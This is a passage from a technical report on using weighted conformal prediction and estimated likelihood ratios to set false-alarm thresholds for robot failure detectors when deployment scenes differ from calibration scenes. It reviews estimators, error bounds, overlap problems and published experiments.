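Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the methods on molecules, not robots. A neural network predicted properties such as toxicity, and conformal prediction turned its outputs into sets of possible labels. They computed the weights from 64-number embeddings taken from the network. The cap was 30, and the first stage of the selective version had to keep at least half of the cases. The table gives the share of sets that missed the true label, averaged over five runs, when the target was 10%.

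| Property | No weights | Logistic classifier | Kernel mean matching | Selective version | Cases kept by selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (AMES) | 30.2% | 10.2% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 71% |
| Enters the brain (BBB-Martins) | 56.1% | 53.3% | 28.1% | 31.5% | 60% |
| Inhibits HIV | 31.6% | 0.3% | 21.3% | 12.0% | 62% |
| Toxic in lab tests (Tox21) | 41.4% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 10.8% | 58% |
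| Blocks a heart channel (hERG) | 8.8% | 9.0% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 77% |

Kernel mean matching greatly reduced the error on four of the five properties, but its error exceeded the 10% target on all five. The logistic classifier met the target on three. One of those three results, on the HIV data, is misleading because the classifier's error was 0.3% at every target from 5% to 50%. An alarm with weights like these would almost never sound, whatever false-alarm rate the engineer chose.

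The paper's headline result is a 55% reduction in the average distance from the target, measured by comparing the selective version with a baseline that estimates densities. The baseline makes predictions for every case, while the selective version does so only for the cases it keeps. Without selection, kernel mean matching reduces the same average by 19%.

The test was also hard. Laghuvarapu and colleagues represented each molecule by a binary fingerprint of its structure and used the 15% farthest from the centre of the dataset as test cases. In fingerprint space, no test molecule could have appeared in the calibration set, so overlap fails by construction and no weights can be exactly right. The embeddings may overlap more than the fingerprints do. A robot that moves from university laboratories to family homes may face a similar gap between calibration and test data.

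### Distances to the nearest neighbours

Another estimator compares the density of the old and new data around a given point. Wang and colleagues applied it to whole trajectories in their study of temporal-logic rules.

1. Turn each covariate into an embedding of d numbers.
2. For a point x, measure the distance r_old(x) to its k-th nearest neighbour among the old embeddings and r_new(x) to its k-th nearest among the new ones.
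3. Set ŵ(x) = (r_old(x)/r_new(x))^d.
4. Rescale the weights to average 1 over a reference set and clip them to a fixed range.

The density around x is roughly k divided by the product of the sample size and the volume of the ball around x that reaches the k-th neighbour. This volume grows as the d-th power of the radius. Dividing the new density by the old one gives the formula in step 3, up to a constant factor that cancels. Calibration rollouts should stay out of the old reference set here too, because each would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero.

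The exponent d makes the weights very sensitive to small differences between r_old and r_new. If r_old is 10% larger than r_new, the weight is 1.6 in five dimensions but about 450 in 64. The embeddings may also lie close to a surface with far fewer than d dimensions, in which case d is the wrong exponent and exaggerates every difference. Clipping hides the problem, but many weights then equal one of the two limits and carry little information about the actual ratio.

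Wang and colleagues learned rules that classify trajectories, such as "from step 17 to step 19, the position stays inside this rectangle". One dataset contained normal and anomalous trajectories from a naval surveillance benchmark. Another came from a simulated robot that had to put a block in a basket without crossing a boundary. The team kept separate data for learning the rule, adapting it to deployment, and calibration. The adaptation used labelled trajectories from deployment, which an engineer with only unlabelled rollouts would not have.

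Wang and colleagues report coverage as curves, without exact figures, and the curves for weighted and ordinary conformal prediction nearly coincide on both datasets. They suggest that adapting the rule had already made the calibration and test scores similarly distributed. If so, setting every weight to 1 would have worked about as well, and the experiment can't show whether the nearest-neighbour estimate of the likelihood ratio was accurate.

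### Fitting the ratio directly

Two older methods choose a flexible formula for w(x), usually a weighted sum of kernels, and fit it straight to the two samples. KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, makes the average of log ŵ over new covariates as large as possible while keeping the average of ŵ over old ones at 1. uLSIF, unconstrained least-squares importance fitting, minimises the squared error between ŵ and w over old scenes. The true ratio is unknown, but since w(x)p(x) = q(x), this is the same as minimising

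½ · (average of ŵ² over old covariates) − (average of ŵ over new covariates).

In practice, uLSIF adds a penalty on large coefficients, and finding the coefficients then only requires solving a system of linear equations. Unlike kernel mean matching, both methods produce a function that an engineer can apply to calibration rollouts and to the current rollout. The estimates still depend on the choice of kernels, and neither method can estimate the ratio where there are no old rollouts.

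### Leaving out the old failures

An engineer who kept only the successful old rollouts for training and calibration may have no others to compare with the new ones. Comparing the new rollouts with successes alone is a mistake because, as noted earlier, it in effect divides each weight by s(x), the probability of success at x, whichever estimator the engineer uses.

In the running example, the weights become 0.375/0.9 = 0.42 for clear tables and 3.5/0.5 = 7 for cluttered tables. The 88 clear-table successes have a total weight of 36.7, and the 12 cluttered-table successes have a total weight of 84. At a cluttered table, the current rollout adds 7, which brings the total to 127.7. The threshold is the score at which the running sum of weights reaches 114.9. The clear-table scores and the 11 lowest cluttered-table scores bring the sum to only 113.7, so the threshold rises from the 11th cluttered-table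 score to the 12th.

A new success at a cluttered table exceeds the highest of the 12 scores with probability 1/13, and the false-alarm rate in new scenes falls from 9% to about 4%. However, a failure at a cluttered table now has to score above every calibration success from such tables to trigger the alarm. The effective sample size also drops from 35 to 24. With a 5% target, the threshold at cluttered tables is infinite under the wrong weights but finite under the correct ones.

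The mistake can also cause more false alarms. Suppose clutter makes the robot move slowly and smoothly, so that successes at cluttered tables all score below those at clear ones. The extra weight on cluttered tables then lowers the threshold. With the 10% target, the false-alarm rate in new scenes is about 14%, compared with just under 10% for the correct weights.

When Laghuvarapu and colleagues calibrate on one class of molecules, they rightly compute weights from all the calibration molecules before selecting the class and rescaling its weights. A robot team can follow the same order if it keeps a record of its failed rollouts. The estimate needs only the first image and the instruction from each rollout, so the team can delete the rest of the video.

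## How errors in the estimated ratio weaken the guarantee

With an estimated ratio ŵ, the guarantee holds exactly for a population that may differ from the real new scenes. The size of that difference limits how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its target.

### The total-variation bound

Lei and Candès (2020) proved an early form of this bound in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. They wanted to predict how patients would have fared under a treatment they did not receive. Treated and untreated patients differ in age and health, so Lei and Candès weighted one group to resemble the other. Mittal and Gupta use nearly the same argument for world models. The proof is simplest if we first ignore success and include every rollout.

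1. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the threshold, so rescale ŵ to average 1 over old scenes. Then ŵ(x)p(x) is a probability density. Let Q̂, the surrogate, be the population with this covariate density and the same rule K for scores and success as before.
2. The estimate ŵ is the exact likelihood ratio between Q̂ and the old scenes. If the engineer fitted it without the calibration rollouts, the earlier proof applies, and a rollout from Q̂ exceeds its threshold with probability at most α.
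3. Hold the calibration set fixed. Whether a new rollout exceeds its threshold now depends only on that rollout. The total variation distance TV(Q, Q̂) is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and Q̂ assign to the same event, so the alarm probability under Q is at most TV(Q, Q̂) higher than under Q̂.
4. Average over calibration sets.

The result is

P(alarm in new scenes) ≤ α + TV(Q, Q̂).

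Scores follow the same rule K in both populations, so the distance depends only on how the covariates differ. If ŵ is rescaled, the distance equals ½E|w(X) − ŵ(X)|, where E is the average over old scenes. This is the penalty in Lei and Candès. Mittal and Gupta also give the looser form E|w − ŵ|, which doesn't require rescaling. It omits the factor of ½ to allow for the effect of rescaling, which on average changes ŵ by at most its original error.

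The distance also limits how far the rate can fall below α. Lei and Candès show that, for bounded weights and scores without ties, the gap is at most the same penalty plus a term proportional to 1/n.

No method can avoid a penalty of this kind. In *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) consider methods that use a finite number of old outcomes and unlabelled new covariates, and that keep an exact guarantee under any shift and any relation between covariates and outcomes. They prove that such methods are useless for continuous data. A failure detector of this kind with a 10% target would sound the alarm at most 10% of the time at any given score, however high.

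### The penalty when calibrating on successes

The false-alarm rate is measured only on successes, so the relevant distance is between the distributions of successes under Q and Q̂. This distance can be larger than TV(Q, Q̂), but by at most a factor of 1/Q(S = 1), where Q(S = 1) is the success rate in new scenes.

To see this, write the two densities as q(x)s(x)/Q(S = 1) and q̂(x)s(x)/Q̂(S = 1), where s(x) is the probability of success at x. Suppose first that the success rate is at least as high in Q as in Q̂. Replacing Q̂(S = 1) with the larger Q(S = 1) lowers the second density, so the first exceeds the second by at most [q(x) − q̂(x)]s(x)/Q(S = 1) wherever it is larger. Since s(x) is at most 1, these differences add up to at most TV(Q, Q̂)/Q(S = 1). If the success rate is higher in Q̂, swapping the two populations gives TV(Q, Q̂)/Q̂(S = 1), which is smaller still. Therefore

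P(alarm | success) ≤ α + TV(Q, Q̂)/Q(S = 1) ≤ α + E|w − ŵ|/Q(S = 1).

With a 50% success rate in new scenes, the penalty can be twice TV(Q, Q̂). Suppose half of the new rollouts take place at glass tables, where the robot always fails, and the rest are split evenly between wooden and steel tables, where it always succeeds. If the estimated ratio implies 50% glass, 35% wood and 15% steel, TV(Q, Q̂) is 10 percentage points. Among successes, however, the surrogate has 70% wood and 30% steel instead of 50% each, so the penalty is 20 points. An estimate of 40% glass, 30% wood and 30% steel is also 10 points off overall, but the penalty is zero because the mix among successes is correct.

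In the running example with clear and cluttered tables, an over-regularised classifier gave cluttered-table successes 3.1 times the weight of clear-table ones instead of 9.3 times. The surrogate then has 43% cluttered tables instead of 70%, so TV(Q, Q̂) is 27 points. The distance among successes is also 27 points here, which gives an upper bound of 37% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing TV(Q, Q̂) by the 62% success rate avoids having to work out the distance among successes, but gives a looser bound of 53%. The actual rate was 17%. It was lower because the bounds must cover an alarm that sounds at every cluttered table and no clear one, whereas this threshold flags about 31% of successes at cluttered tables.

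### From classifier loss to ratio error

The bound depends on the true ratio, which the engineer doesn't know. Mittal and Gupta connect it to something closer to what an engineer can measure, the log loss of the domain classifier. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the pool of old and new covariates. Let Δ be the excess log loss, the amount by which this average exceeds that of a perfect classifier. Let ρ be the share of new covariates in the pool, and suppose that clipping keeps the classifier's output between γ and 1 − γ. Then

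E|w − ŵ| ≤ √(Δ/2) / (ργ).

The proof compares the classifier's output h(x) with the true probability η(x) that a covariate is new. Up to a constant, the error in the ratio is the difference between the two odds, |η − h|/[(1 − η)(1 − h)]. Old covariates make up a share 1 − η of the pool at x, so averaging over old scenes cancels the factor 1 − η and leaves

E|w − ŵ| = (1/ρ) × the pool average of |η − h|/(1 − h).

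The bound follows because the denominator 1 − h is at least γ and the average of |η − h| is at most √(Δ/2). The second limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by differences in log loss. Without the cancellation, the bound would contain γ² instead of γ.

The bound is loose mostly because it replaces 1 − h with γ everywhere. With γ = 0.05, it multiplies every classifier error by 20, although the true multiplier is 2 where the classifier outputs 0.5. In the robot experiment described below, the surrogate was within 0.9 percentage points of the target population, so the total-variation bound guaranteed about 89% coverage for a 90% target. The log-loss bound guaranteed between 66.5% and 72.4%. Reducing its penalty to 5 points would have required an excess log loss of about 3 millionths, one seventeenth of the lowest value in the experiment.

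An engineer can measure a classifier's log loss on held-out rollouts, but not how far it exceeds a perfect classifier's. Mittal and Gupta could calculate this excess because they had constructed both populations. They also give a formula that bounds it from the sample size alone. For a choice among 100 candidate classifiers that includes the perfect one, limiting the penalty to 5 points at 95% confidence would require about 15 trillion covariates. The result is a good reason to train domain classifiers with log loss, but it can't be used to certify a robot's false-alarm rate.

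Evidence that old and new covariates lie close together does not show that the total variation distance between their distributions is small. Mittal and Gupta give an example in which old covariates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while new ones are alternately 50% more and 50% less common on thin strips of that interval. The total variation distance is 0.25 however thin the strips are, but the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other shrinks towards zero as the strips get thinner.

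### The Franka world-model experiment

The Franka recordings that Mittal and Gupta resampled contain 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes. Folding accounts for 43 of the transitions, picking for 74 and pushing for 75. Each transition contains two camera frames, the robot's movement and the next frame. A frozen world model predicted the visual features of the next frame, and the score was the size of its prediction error. The target coverage was 90%, and a miss again corresponds to a false alarm.

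To create a shift, they ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved and scaled the ranks to a number g between −1 and 1. They drew calibration transitions with probability proportional to exp(−λg), which favours small movements, and test transitions with probability proportional to exp(λg), which favours large ones. The world model made larger errors on large movements, with a correlation of 0.80 between g and the score. For each shift strength λ, they drew 500 calibration and 10,000 test transitions and repeated the procedure 50 times. They estimated the ratio by fitting a logistic regression on g to a separate sample.

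| Shift strength λ | Distance between old and new | Coverage, no weights | Coverage, true weights | Coverage, learned weights | Coverage, learned weights clipped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

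The learned weights did as well as the true ones at every shift strength. At the strongest shift, they raised the threshold by 36%.

The conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The classifier received the number g that defined the shift, and the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of g, as logistic regression assumes. An engineer who compares kitchens from camera images has neither advantage. Both populations contained the same 192 transitions, so overlap was complete, and each transition kept its score, so the covariate-shift premise held by construction. The predictions covered one step, not a whole rollout, and calibration did not depend on success. Drawing repeatedly from a fixed pool also removes the dependence between transitions of the same episode, so the 50 repetitions give no information about a sixteenth episode.

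### The effect of clipping

Clipping at 5 replaces every learned weight above 5 with 5. At the strongest shift, true weights ranged from 0.05 to 20, and about half of the movements in the test population had a true weight above 5. Clipping raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage from 90.9% to 83.8%, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 9% to 16%.

The total-variation bound explains the drop. Clipped weights are exact for a different surrogate population, which has too few large movements. Its total-variation distance from the test population was 18.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the unclipped weights' surrogate. The bound therefore allowed coverage as low as 71%, though the actual loss was smaller. With a milder shift of λ = 1, clipping lowered coverage by only one point, and at λ = 0.5 it changed nothing because no weight reached the cap.

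Leaving large weights unclipped can make the predicted regions larger even when the weights are correct. In *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025) located radio transmitters from the signal strength at base stations, some of which were switched off more often after calibration. They knew the exact ratio. With 500 calibration points, the predicted regions were about as small under a large shift as under none, but with 100 points the large shift made them much larger. Unlike clipping, adding calibration data reduces this effect without changing the target population.

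Clipping can still help when the classifier has exaggerated the largest weights, because the cap then moves the surrogate closer to the new scenes. The Franka weights were accurate before clipping, so the experiment measures the harm of capping correct weights and doesn't show how to treat unreliable ones.

### When a wrong ratio does little harm

The clutter example suggests that the damage from bad weights depends on the scores as well. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, make this precise. For a failure detector, their upper bound on the long-run false-alarm rate is

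α + Δ_w·Δ_s + Δ_shift + η,

and it holds for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, where the engineer chooses δ. All four terms after α refer to successful rollouts:

- Δ_w is E|w − ŵ| for ŵ rescaled to average 1, or twice the total variation distance.
- Δ_s is half the largest gap, at any one threshold, between the false-alarm rates at two covariate values.
- Δ_shift is the change in the false-alarm rate caused by a failure of the covariate-shift premise.
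- η is sampling error, which shrinks as the calibration set grows.

Because Δ_s is at most one half, the product never exceeds the total variation distance. If the false-alarm rates for the two kinds of table never differed by more than 20 points, the 27-point distance in the clutter example would weaken the guarantee by about 5 points. If the rates didn't differ at all, the guarantee would hold in full with any weights. In the actual example, some threshold separates the two kinds completely, so the product equals the 27-point distance.

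Lou and Luo also prove that the product can't be made smaller in general. Suppose two kinds of table are equally common in old and new scenes, and a threshold flags 20% of successes at the first kind and none at the second. If the estimated weights are 0.5 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second, when both should be 1, the false-alarm rate estimated from the weighted calibration data is 5%, but the true rate is 10%. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which equals the 5-point gap between the two rates.

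Nothing similarly reduces the premise term. In the earlier example, the slippery worktops added 25 percentage points to the false-alarm rate even though the ratio was exactly right. Lou and Luo stress that no statistic from unlabelled data can reveal this term. The sampling term can also be large. With 10,000 successful rollouts in the clutter example and δ = 0.1, the simplest version of η is still about 22 percentage points, though a refined version depends mainly on the effective sample size rather than the largest weight.

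The method chooses a threshold that should meet the target for most calibration sets, not just on average. It multiplies each calibration weight by an independent random number from an exponential distribution, adds a similar random weight for the unseen rollout, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Each draw is one plausible distribution of scores in new scenes. After many draws, the method takes the smallest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α in, say, 95% of them. If the weighted empirical quantile is higher, it uses that instead.

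The table gives the share of trials in which the error rate exceeded a 10% target. Lou and Luo wanted this share to be at most 5%.

| Data | Bayesian method without weights | Ordinary weighted method | Weighted Bayesian method | Weighted Bayesian method, true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 92.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
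| Wealth from satellite images (PovertyMap) | 29.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% | unknown |

The ordinary weighted method met the target on average in all three tests, which is all it guarantees. The Bayesian version achieved its reliability by making wider predictions, 22% wider in the simulation. Its result on satellite images covers only the 747 of 2,600 data splits that passed a check for overlap.

The clothing images also show how a bad ratio can go unnoticed. Lou and Luo made the test set harder by favouring images on which an image classifier was uncertain. When the domain classifier received explicit measures of that uncertainty, 6.5% of trials missed the target, compared with 28.0% when it received only the image classifier's list of class probabilities and could not represent the shift. In the second case, the estimated weights had moved towards 1, so the effective sample size stayed near 80%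 of the full sample and did not reveal the error.

### Double robustness

A second model, which estimates the distribution of scores at each covariate value, can compensate for a poor estimate of the likelihood ratio. A method that uses both estimates is doubly robust if it works in large samples when either one is accurate.

Lei and Candès obtain this property by changing the score. An engineer could use separate data to estimate the 90th percentile of successful rollout scores at each x, then subtract the estimate at each rollout's x from that rollout's score. If the estimate is accurate, 10% of successes score above zero in every kind of scene, so the weighted threshold is near zero whatever the weights are, and the false-alarm rate is near 10%. If the percentile estimate is poor but the ratio is accurate, the weighted guarantee still holds. The conformal procedure stays the same, and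 the new score would also help a customer whose tables are all cluttered.

Yang and colleagues build the correction into the threshold instead. Let m̂(t, x) be the estimated probability that a score at x is at most t. Ignoring success for the moment, their threshold is the smallest t for which

Σ ŵ(xᵢ)[1{Vᵢ ≤ t} − m̂(t, xᵢ)] + Σ [m̂(t, xⱼ) − (1 − α)] ≥ 0.

The indicator 1{Vᵢ ≤ t} is 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise. The second sum, over new covariates, uses the score model to predict how many new rollouts will score at most t. The first sum, over old rollouts, corrects that prediction using the model's weighted errors. If the score model is correct, its errors average to zero under any weights. If the ratio is correct, the correction removes the model's bias. The weights must be the classifier's actual odds, because a constant factor no longer cancels.

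The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two models' errors, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Yang and colleagues put the error of Lei and Candès's method at the smaller of the two models' errors. If both models had errors of 0.1, they would contribute about 0.01 with the product and 0.1 with Lei and Candès's method, before constants. Lou and Luo's bound for the ordinary weighted threshold has a similar product, so that threshold can provide part of this advantage when the score behaves alike in all scenes.

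For false alarms, the equation's second sum must also weight each new rollout by its chance of success, s(x), because the new covariates include those of rollouts that will fail. Ordinary weighting doesn't need this step because s(x) cancels. The doubly robust version requires either a model of s(x) or a calibration set that includes old failures.

In tests with a 90% coverage target, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary weighted conformal prediction gave infinitely wide intervals for more than half of the predictions on simulated data and more than 90% on the airfoil measurements. Its coverage was over 7 points above the target, while their method stayed close to the target with much narrower intervals. Tibshirani and colleagues had got 91% coverage with estimated weights on the same airfoil measurements, which would be impossible if most intervals were infinite. Extreme weight estimates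 probably explain much of the difference.

For a robot, the classifier and the score model are likely to be inaccurate in the same scenes. If few old rollouts took place at cluttered tables, the classifier has little data to estimate their weight, and the score model has equally little to learn how successful rollouts behave there. Double robustness helps most when one model has an independent source of information, such as a simulator that supplies extra successful rollouts at cluttered tables.

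### The missing robot test

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that calibrates a robot failure detector with estimated likelihood ratios and measures the detector's false alarms in new scenes. The Franka experiment has the most similar data, but it concerns a world model's prediction errors and has no successes or failures to tell apart.

Recent failure detectors handle changed conditions in ways other than weighting. *SAFECAST* adds contrast sets with altered images and instructions to the data used to train the probe and set its threshold. *VLA-Scope* (2026) predicts the type of change from the first image and the instruction, the same covariate that weighting would use, but feeds the prediction into the failure score. Ma and colleagues set their alarm band from successes on familiar tasks. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* averages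 thresholds over 32 random splits of the normal rollouts, so the threshold depends less on any one split but still reflects the old conditions.

Outside robotics, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* comes closer to the whole method, since it calibrates on normal cases only and estimates the weights with logistic regression. In its example, weighting restored control of the share of flagged cases that were actually normal, at a 10% target, but the shift lay along a single summary of the covariates. A single camera image has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift to the difficulty of computing the required weights, especially in high-dimensional spaces.

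## Camera images, embeddings and the overlap between scenes

Weighting can only reuse old rollouts that resemble the new ones, and few may do so when the covariate is a camera image.

### When the ratio does not exist

Overlap requires that every set A of covariate values with positive probability Q(A) in new scenes also has positive probability P(A) in old scenes. Tibshirani and colleagues assume this condition, called absolute continuity, in their coverage result. The likelihood ratio w has to turn old probabilities into new ones, so the old-scene average of w(X)·1{X in A} must equal Q(A) for every set A. If A has probability zero in old scenes, this average is zero for any choice of w, so no function can serve as the ratio when Q(A) is positive.

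Suppose that 20% of successful rollouts in new scenes involve a green towel and that no old rollout does. Exact weights for the other 80% keep their false-alarm rate at or below a 10% target, but the rate for rollouts with the green towel could be as high as 100%. The overall rate could therefore reach 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%.

A domain classifier outputs finite odds for an image of a green towel even when the old data contain no green towels, so the weights look usable. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common mistake of treating this missing overlap as a problem of high variance. Capping the weights makes the numbers more stable but adds no information about green towels. The paper distinguishes missing overlap from thin overlap, where the density ratio exists but has no upper limit. More data does help with thin overlap,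 though often slowly.

Every scene that can occur after the move must have been possible before it, but the reverse is not required. Old scenes that never occur after the move get a weight of zero, which wastes their rollouts but does not affect the guarantee.

Overlap can also fail for trivial reasons. If the new camera has a dead pixel that is always black, and the old camera never recorded pure black at that spot, no new image could have come from the old camera. The density ratio between new and old raw images then does not exist, even if the robot behaves exactly as before.

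### How small differences add up

A richer covariate makes the covariate-shift premise easier to believe but can destroy overlap. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues examine the same tension in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (2017), which concerns studies that compare treated and untreated people. The more facts researchers record about each person, the better those facts predict who received the treatment. For a robot, old and new scenes take the place of the two groups of people. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also covers this tension in its chapter on overlap.

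D'Amour and colleagues study strict overlap, which requires the probability that a covariate belongs to the new group to lie between η and 1 − η everywhere. In a pool with equal numbers of old and new covariates, η = 0.1 keeps the likelihood ratio between 1/9 and 9. No domain classifier can then be more than 90% accurate, because even the best guess is wrong at least 10% of the time at every x. If a domain classifier is 99% accurate on held-out rollouts, the ratio must be far above 9 or far below 1/9 for some x.

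Many very small differences can together produce such accuracy. Suppose a scene has d independent yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a window behind the table, and each is present in 50% of old scenes and 60% of new ones. For one feature, the ratio w is 1.2 if it is present and 0.8 if it is absent, so the average of w² over old scenes is 1.04. For all d features, the average is 1.04^d, and the effective sample size is about n/1.04^d.

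| Number of features | Accuracy of the best classifier | Effective sample size, share of calibration rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 96% |
| 10 | 63% | 68% |
| 100 | 84% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log w(X) over new scenes, measured in nats. Strict overlap with η = 0.1 limits the divergence to 1.76 nats, however many features there are. But each feature increases the divergence by whatever information it carries beyond the earlier ones. In the example each feature adds 0.02 nats, so strict overlap fails by the 88th feature.

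Pixels in camera images are strongly correlated, so the problem is less severe than the pixel count suggests. Dimming a lamp darkens the whole image but is only one difference. D'Amour and colleagues account for this correlation in their bound on how far feature averages can differ under overlap. With 8,192 uncorrelated features and η = 0.1, the old and new averages can differ by only 0.03 standard deviations for a typical feature. If a few underlying causes drive most of the variation, much larger differences are compatible with overlap. But moving to another kitchen changes the walls, the window, the worktop, the lamps and the camera mount all at once.

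The same multiplication happens over time. Chen and colleagues show that if the ratios at successive steps are independent and identically distributed in the old data, the average squared ratio grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. If the average is 1.04 for one step, it is about 2,550 for 200 steps. This is another reason not to use the whole observation stream as the covariate.

An engineer could decline to use the detector in scenes with extreme classifier probabilities, much as selective kernel mean matching drops poorly supported cases. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of the pool with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most ten times the best classifier's error rate. If that classifier errs on 1% of inputs, at most 10% of the pool remains.

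### Classifiers and distant distributions

A small error in a probability near 1 barely affects the log loss but can change the odds enormously. When old and new scenes are very different, a classifier can therefore be almost perfect and still give badly wrong odds. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, and in their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats.

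The demonstration used two normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. The classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the true density ratio exactly. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the parameter value that minimised its loss was still far from the correct one. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

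Their remedy, telescoping, inserts a chain of intermediate distributions p₁, …, pₘ₋₁ between the new density q and the old density p:

q/p = (q/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) ⋯ (pₘ₋₁/p).

To create the intermediate samples, the method pairs new and old covariates at random and mixes each pair as √(1 − a²)·x_new + a·x_old, with a rising from 0 to 1 along the chain. It then trains a classifier to distinguish each distribution from the next. Neighbouring distributions are close together, so the classifier can't separate them easily, and its odds give a more accurate estimate of their density ratio. Multiplying these ratios gives the estimate of q/p.

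In the toy problem, telescoping did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In a test with 320-dimensional normal distributions, telescoping gave accurate estimates up to 80 nats, while single classifiers became severely inaccurate above 20.

One weakness is that each classifier trains on its own mixtures, but all of them must be accurate at the same real image because their estimates are multiplied together. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and found no harm from it in their experiments. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) warns that a classifier may be evaluated where it had almost no training data. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) notes that a short chain leaves part of the chasm in place, and *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio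 Estimation* (2025) adds that a longer one takes more computation and may still not be enough.

A successor called DRE-∞ replaces the chain with a continuous path and adds up the changes in log density along it. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) compares it with another path method, D³RE, at known divergences. Both still lose accuracy as the distributions move apart. With 200 evaluations along the path, the mean squared error of DRE-∞ was 0.02 at 10 nats, 0.50 at 30 and 3.31 at 40. For D³RE it rose from less than 0.01 at 10 nats to 57 at 40.

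Even a perfect estimate at these distances would be of little use for setting an alarm threshold. The average of w over new scenes is at least e^KL, so the effective sample size is at most about e^(−KL) times the number of calibration rollouts. At a KL divergence of 3 nats, this limit is 5% of the rollouts, and at 20 nats it is two billionths. The weights therefore become useless long before the density chasm makes them hard to estimate. Telescoping can fix a classifier's underestimate of a huge ratio, but the correct threshold will then usually be infinite.

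### A ceiling on the effective sample size

*VLA-Scope* measures how easily a classifier can separate robot scenes. Its covariate is an embedding of the first image and the instruction. The policy converts both into tokens of 4,096 numbers each. The embedding joins the average of the image tokens to the average of the text tokens, giving 8,192 numbers.

The test used ten simulated tasks, with 500 inputs under the original conditions and 1,400 under changed ones, 200 for each of seven changes: background, camera, instruction wording, light, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting position. A logistic regression, a linear classifier, was trained on nine tasks at a time to distinguish changed inputs from original ones, then tested on the tenth. Its ROC-AUC was 0.945, meaning that a random changed input scored higher than a random original one 94.5% of the time. At the chosen cutoff,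 it flagged 84.6% of changed inputs and 6.2% of original ones.

These rates limit the effective sample size for any correct weights that use the embedding. Let A be the set of flagged inputs and Aᶜ the rest. The average weight of old inputs in A is Q(A)/P(A). Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average, A contributes at least Q(A)²/P(A) to the old-scene average of w². The same argument applies to Aᶜ. In large samples, therefore,

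n_eff/n ≤ 1 / (Q(A)²/P(A) + Q(Aᶜ)²/P(Aᶜ)).

With Q(A) = 0.846 and P(A) = 0.062, the ceiling is about 9%. The table repeats the calculation as if all new scenes had the same kind of change.

| Change in new scenes | Flagged inputs | Ceiling on effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, equally common | 84.6% | 9% |
| Camera | 100% | 6% |
| Robot's starting position | 93.5% | 7% |
| Background | 91% | 7% |
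| Image noise | 89% | 8% |
| Instruction wording | 85% | 9% |
| Light | 72.5% | 12% |
| Object layout | 61% | 16% |

This report calculates the ceilings from the detection rates in *VLA-Scope*, which does not report them itself. They are subject to sampling error because the 6.2% rate comes from only 31 of 500 inputs. A 95% interval for that rate is about 4.4% to 8.7%, which puts the overall ceiling between 6% and 12%. The actual uncertainty is somewhat larger because the inputs come from only ten tasks.

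The calculation also covers all rollouts, whereas a failure detector is calibrated on successes. The paper's figures allow a partial correction. The classifier missed 216 changed inputs, and 45 of those rollouts failed. The other 171 succeeded, so the classifier flagged 580 of the 751 successful rollouts with changed inputs, or 77%. If it also flags 6.2% of old successes, the ceiling for successes is about 10%.

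With a ceiling this low, the alarm may not work at all. The average weight of a flagged input is 0.846/0.062, or 13.6. At a 10% target, a scene with this weight needs about 123 calibration rollouts for a finite threshold. Estimating the ratio better cannot raise the ceiling, and a more accurate classifier would show that it is even lower.

The test was severe in that every new scene contained a deliberate change. If half of the new scenes looked like the old ones, the ceiling would rise to about 27%.

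A visible difference doesn't always cause failure. Of the 1,400 rollouts under changed conditions, 751 succeeded, including 72.5% of those with a changed layout and 22.5% of those with a changed camera. So weighting on the full embedding discards most of the calibration data partly because of differences that may be irrelevant. But a difference may still matter for the threshold when the robot succeeds, because the failure scores may be higher. In the same tests, the failure score in *VLA-Scope* reached 0.5 at least once by step 60 in 51% of the successful rollouts. *VLA-Scope* doesn't report a matching figure for the original conditions.

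### Weighting on fewer features

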